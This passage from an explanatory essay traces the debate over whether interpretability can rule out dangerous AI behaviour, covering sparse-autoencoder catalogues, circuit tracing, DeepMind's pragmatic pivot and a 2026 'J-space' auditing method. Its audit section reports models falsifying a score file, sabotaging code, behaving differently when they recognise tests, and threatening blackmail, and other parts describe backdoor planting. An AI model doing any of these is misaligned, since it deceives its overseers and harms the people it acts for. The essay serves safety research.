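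∀u ∈ U: B(u) → ∃f ∈ W: A(f, u)

The claim is that the model never behaves badly without activating at least one watched feature. This is much easier to satisfy than a claim that no dangerous circuit exists, since the developers can respond when a watched feature activates. But it still covers every input, and they support it with tests on a few models.

Three successes out of three are weak evidence. If the method caught only 37% of misbehaving models, it would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. To be 95% confident of a detection rate of 95%, the developers would need 59 successes in a row, and the models trained for the test would have to resemble models that are actually dangerous. The sketch therefore adds a game in which one team tries to build a misbehaving model that escapes the other team's whole procedure. It isn't clear what should count as winning, because if the defenders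 lose one round, improve their method and win all the later ones, they may have learned to catch only that kind of model.

The sketch also includes a way to deal with features the autoencoder might miss. The developers first measure how many examples an attacker must plant in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They then measure how many examples an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. Suppose the attacker needs 1,000 and the autoencoder needs 100. If the developers train the autoencoder on 20% of the data, it will see about 200 examples of the backdoor, twice as many as it needs. They expect misbehaviour that arises naturally to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the autoencoder should learn features for that too.

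If an attacker needs only 50 examples, however, even the full training data contains too few. Dictionary size is another obstacle. A thousand occurrences in a trillion tokens is one in a billion, so Templeton and colleagues' rule calls for a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries. Anthropic concedes that the experiment might not make it practical to rule out missing features.

The developers must also never use the watched features in training, because the model could learn to misbehave without activating them. The model may represent its own intention to carry out a harmful plan the same way it represents Voldemort's when writing about him, so there may be no set of features that is active only when something is wrong. Whether a feature is dangerous may depend on the circuit it belongs to. After a very long conversation, the model's representations may also differ from those the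 autoencoder was trained on.

Anthropic's post concludes that none of the three sketches fully succeeds. It treats a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety as probably infeasible, and proposes that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of a catastrophe. Some of the people who wanted to say in 2023 that a model "will never lie" worked at Anthropic.

### From a guarantee to a "brain scan"

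In March 2025, Anthropic published papers on circuit tracing, a method that maps how features activate one another as a model answers a prompt. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a feature for "capital" leads to "Austin". The researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It leaves some of the computation in unexplained error terms, and it doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Each map also covers only one prompt, whereas an auditor would need evidence covering all prompts to say that a model has no dangerous circuit.

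Amodei, who helped develop the idea of enumerative safety in 2022, described a similar but weaker long-run goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wants researchers to be able to give a model a "brain scan" that has a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Both goals allow for an incomplete catalogue of features, unlike the claim that a model will never behave dangerously.

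He thought a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet. He also thought a model might contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had traced a small number by hand. Even if researchers knew every concept and circuit, he wrote, there would still be a gap between the theory and its practical use. He pointed to experiments like the auditing game as a way to close that gap.

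Amodei still hoped that if people could look inside models, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks", meaning the tricks users use to get around a model's restrictions. He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he worried that such models could arrive by 2026 or 2027. For the time being, he opposed laws requiring companies to run these diagnostics, because it wasn't clear what the laws should ask them to do.

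### Objections from inside and outside the field

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to this argument soon afterwards. He first meant to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected his text when he noticed that Amodei hadn't quite made it. Nanda had once believed the claim himself. The reasoning is that a deceptive model can give its testers the answers they want, but that faking its own thoughts would be much harder.

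Nanda now thought that ruling out dangerous behaviour would depend more on behavioural tests than on interpretability. Feature catalogues miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model computes to check them against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guessed that deception would be in the cleaner part that is easier to interpret, but he wasn't sure. He also asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to show that it has no deceptive circuits.

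He used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though he didn't think the exact figure mattered. He expected neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to reach that level for systems far more capable than people, and recommended combining imperfect methods whose mistakes are unrelated. If a behavioural audit misses 10% of dangerous models, a feature search misses half, and their mistakes are independent, only 5% will get past both. Reducing this to 0.1% would take six more independent searches that each miss half, and searches that all use the same activations are unlikely to be independent.

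If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This might let them make the fifth premise true by construction instead of having to prove an absence. But Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when run on the catalogue's reconstruction, performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The reconstruction could also carry hidden information in the exact strengths of the features, which the labels don't describe.

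Nanda was less sure about the distant future. If huge numbers of AI systems do research, they might inspect every entry in a dictionary, and he didn't think he could predict what else they would find. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours in July 2025, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field is "probably dead".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in the online magazine AI Frontiers in May 2025 that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and that a description short enough for a person to understand won't capture how such a system behaves. They wanted researchers to work from the top down by finding how a model represents a concept such as honesty and then measuring or changing that representation directly.

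Proponents already had two replies to this kind of criticism. One is Olah's warning about the false dog-head detector. A reading for honesty could likewise consist of things that usually accompany honesty, and it would fail when honesty and those things don't occur together. The other is Bushnaq's argument that a much shorter description of a capable model must exist, but Hendrycks and Hiscott can accept this and still doubt that anyone could read that description. Olah concedes that part of their point is a real problem when he describes "zooming out" as a hurdle.

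### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda's team acted on his view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, the team announced that it had turned away from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering". It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for the real goal. For example, researchers might have to find a hidden objective in a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

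The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Its members now call some of their decisions tactical errors, because they judged progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations. The reconstruction error fell, but they didn't know how low it needed to be or how it affected anything they wanted to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison in which a linear probe beat catalogue features on unfamiliar requests. They still consider autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

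Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and the team's essay both use the same example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To suppress the model's recognition of tests, researchers subtracted a single direction, found by comparing the activations from one pair of contrasting prompts. The model's rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple method, despite the work that had gone into them.

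The team also gives technical reasons for doubting that anyone will soon reverse-engineer a whole model. One is self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. If a component adds 5 to the score for an answer and later components add back 4 after its removal, the score falls by only 1, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the component hardly matters. Another reason is that current models increasingly write long chains of reasoning, call tools and act over many turns, so more of the algorithm lies outside any single run of the network. Segerie raised the same difficulty with the example of a model that follows a recipe book.

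In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie had also proposed in 2023 that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The DeepMind team follows a similar rule, starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. But the team doesn't claim that the ambitious programme is useless or should stop. They call it one bet among several and admit that it might work with more time and investment.

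They do think that others should judge ambitious work by its results on tasks instead of its reconstruction error. This is reasonable advice for choosing research projects, but it doesn't suit enumerative safety very well. Tasks can show that a tool finds things, but the fifth premise is about what the tool leaves out. A catalogue could help with every task researchers set and still omit the one feature that matters. Reconstruction error does measure what is left out, though poorly.

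Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on both the GPT-4 catalogue and weight-sparse models, defended the ambitious programme that same month, arguing that researchers should still aim to understand fully how networks work. He thinks knowledge of mechanisms is most valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as with a model that is honest and one that is only pretending to be. He also expects this knowledge to carry over better to future systems, and he sees real progress in the small circuits of weight-sparse models. One commenter on the DeepMind essay added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used.

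Gao's example of the two models is a strong argument for wanting to understand mechanisms. It doesn't show that researchers will achieve this for a commercial model, and his own team doubted that weight-sparse models would ever match the most capable ones. The two programmes disagree more about how much to invest in a distant goal than about the current evidence.

### A shorter list made of words

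In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes a different approach to deciding what belongs on the list. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in a model's activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activation h at one token changes the final activations at that token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts, which gives a table of numbers J. If W is the table that the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then

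scores(h) = W · norm(J h)

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Averaging is important because a direction might raise the chance of "fraud" in one peculiar context and lower it in another. Only a direction that works across many contexts gets a high average. The researchers then define the "J-space" as all the activations that can come from adding together a few of these word directions.

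According to Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space contains a few dozen concepts at any moment, which make up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, Claude answered that the animal that spins webs has six legs.

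This gives auditors a much smaller set to inspect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each layer has 50,000 directions, and someone reading one per second would finish in under 14 hours. Each direction also comes with a label. But the list is complete only because the researchers defined it that way, and every model with the same vocabulary has the same list. It includes "fraud" and "secretly" whether or not the model is honest, so an auditor would learn nothing about the model by reading it. She has to check which words are active on particular inputs, which means relying on a sample of inputs again.

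The July 2026 work is more useful for the last of the five premises. If a model can deceive people deliberately only by reasoning in its J-space, an auditor who watches the few dozen words in it doesn't need to understand the other nine-tenths of the model's activity. In 2023 Olah had hoped to limit the problem to deliberate failures but couldn't say what "deliberate" meant inside a network, and the J-space at least gives researchers something to measure.

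Some of the audit results are encouraging. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score file in a test, "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values. A model that researchers had trained to sabotage code had "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" in its J-space at the start of ordinary coding answers, while an unmodified model had no such words there. In a test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail.

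Another experiment shows why an auditor can't ignore the rest of the model. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the text, it wrote fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills apparently don't need the J-space. Similarly, the chemical plant's model might have learned from thousands of reports to give inspectors a good figure without anything resembling deliberate reasoning. An auditor could replace "inspector" with "engineer" in its J-space and see whether the stated figure changes from 45 to 80. If it does, she has found the problem, but if it doesn't, the model may still be lying automatically.

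The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to single tokens, although the researchers have extensions for longer phrases. It gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. An activation can be written as a sum of word directions in many ways, so the researchers have to choose how many words to allow. They describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete picture of the underlying structure.

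The researchers also found that training could change the J-space. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then became active even in conversations without interruptions, and the model behaved better. Removing those words undid most of the improvement, which suggests that they contributed to it. This result also makes auditing harder, because words that a developer has shaped through training are no longer a fully independent check.

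### Withdrawn, narrowed and maintained

Nanda explicitly withdrew his earlier belief that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, and his team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Both decisions are some evidence against the claim, because the people who made them had worked on the methods for years and could have kept reporting better reconstruction scores. As the team acknowledges, the decisions don't prove that the goal is impossible.

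Anthropic's researchers narrowed the claim but did not abandon it. The 2024 safety case covers sabotage by a model under observation, and Amodei's brain scan would find most problems with high probability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". An incomplete feature search can help support such a conclusion because the search only has to make a problem less likely.

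Gao still defends full understanding as a goal, and Amodei still hopes for an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. Both sides of the dispute still share a more modest belief that researchers can sometimes find information inside a model that its answers don't reveal. For this reason, Nanda thinks the field is still worth the investment. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe.
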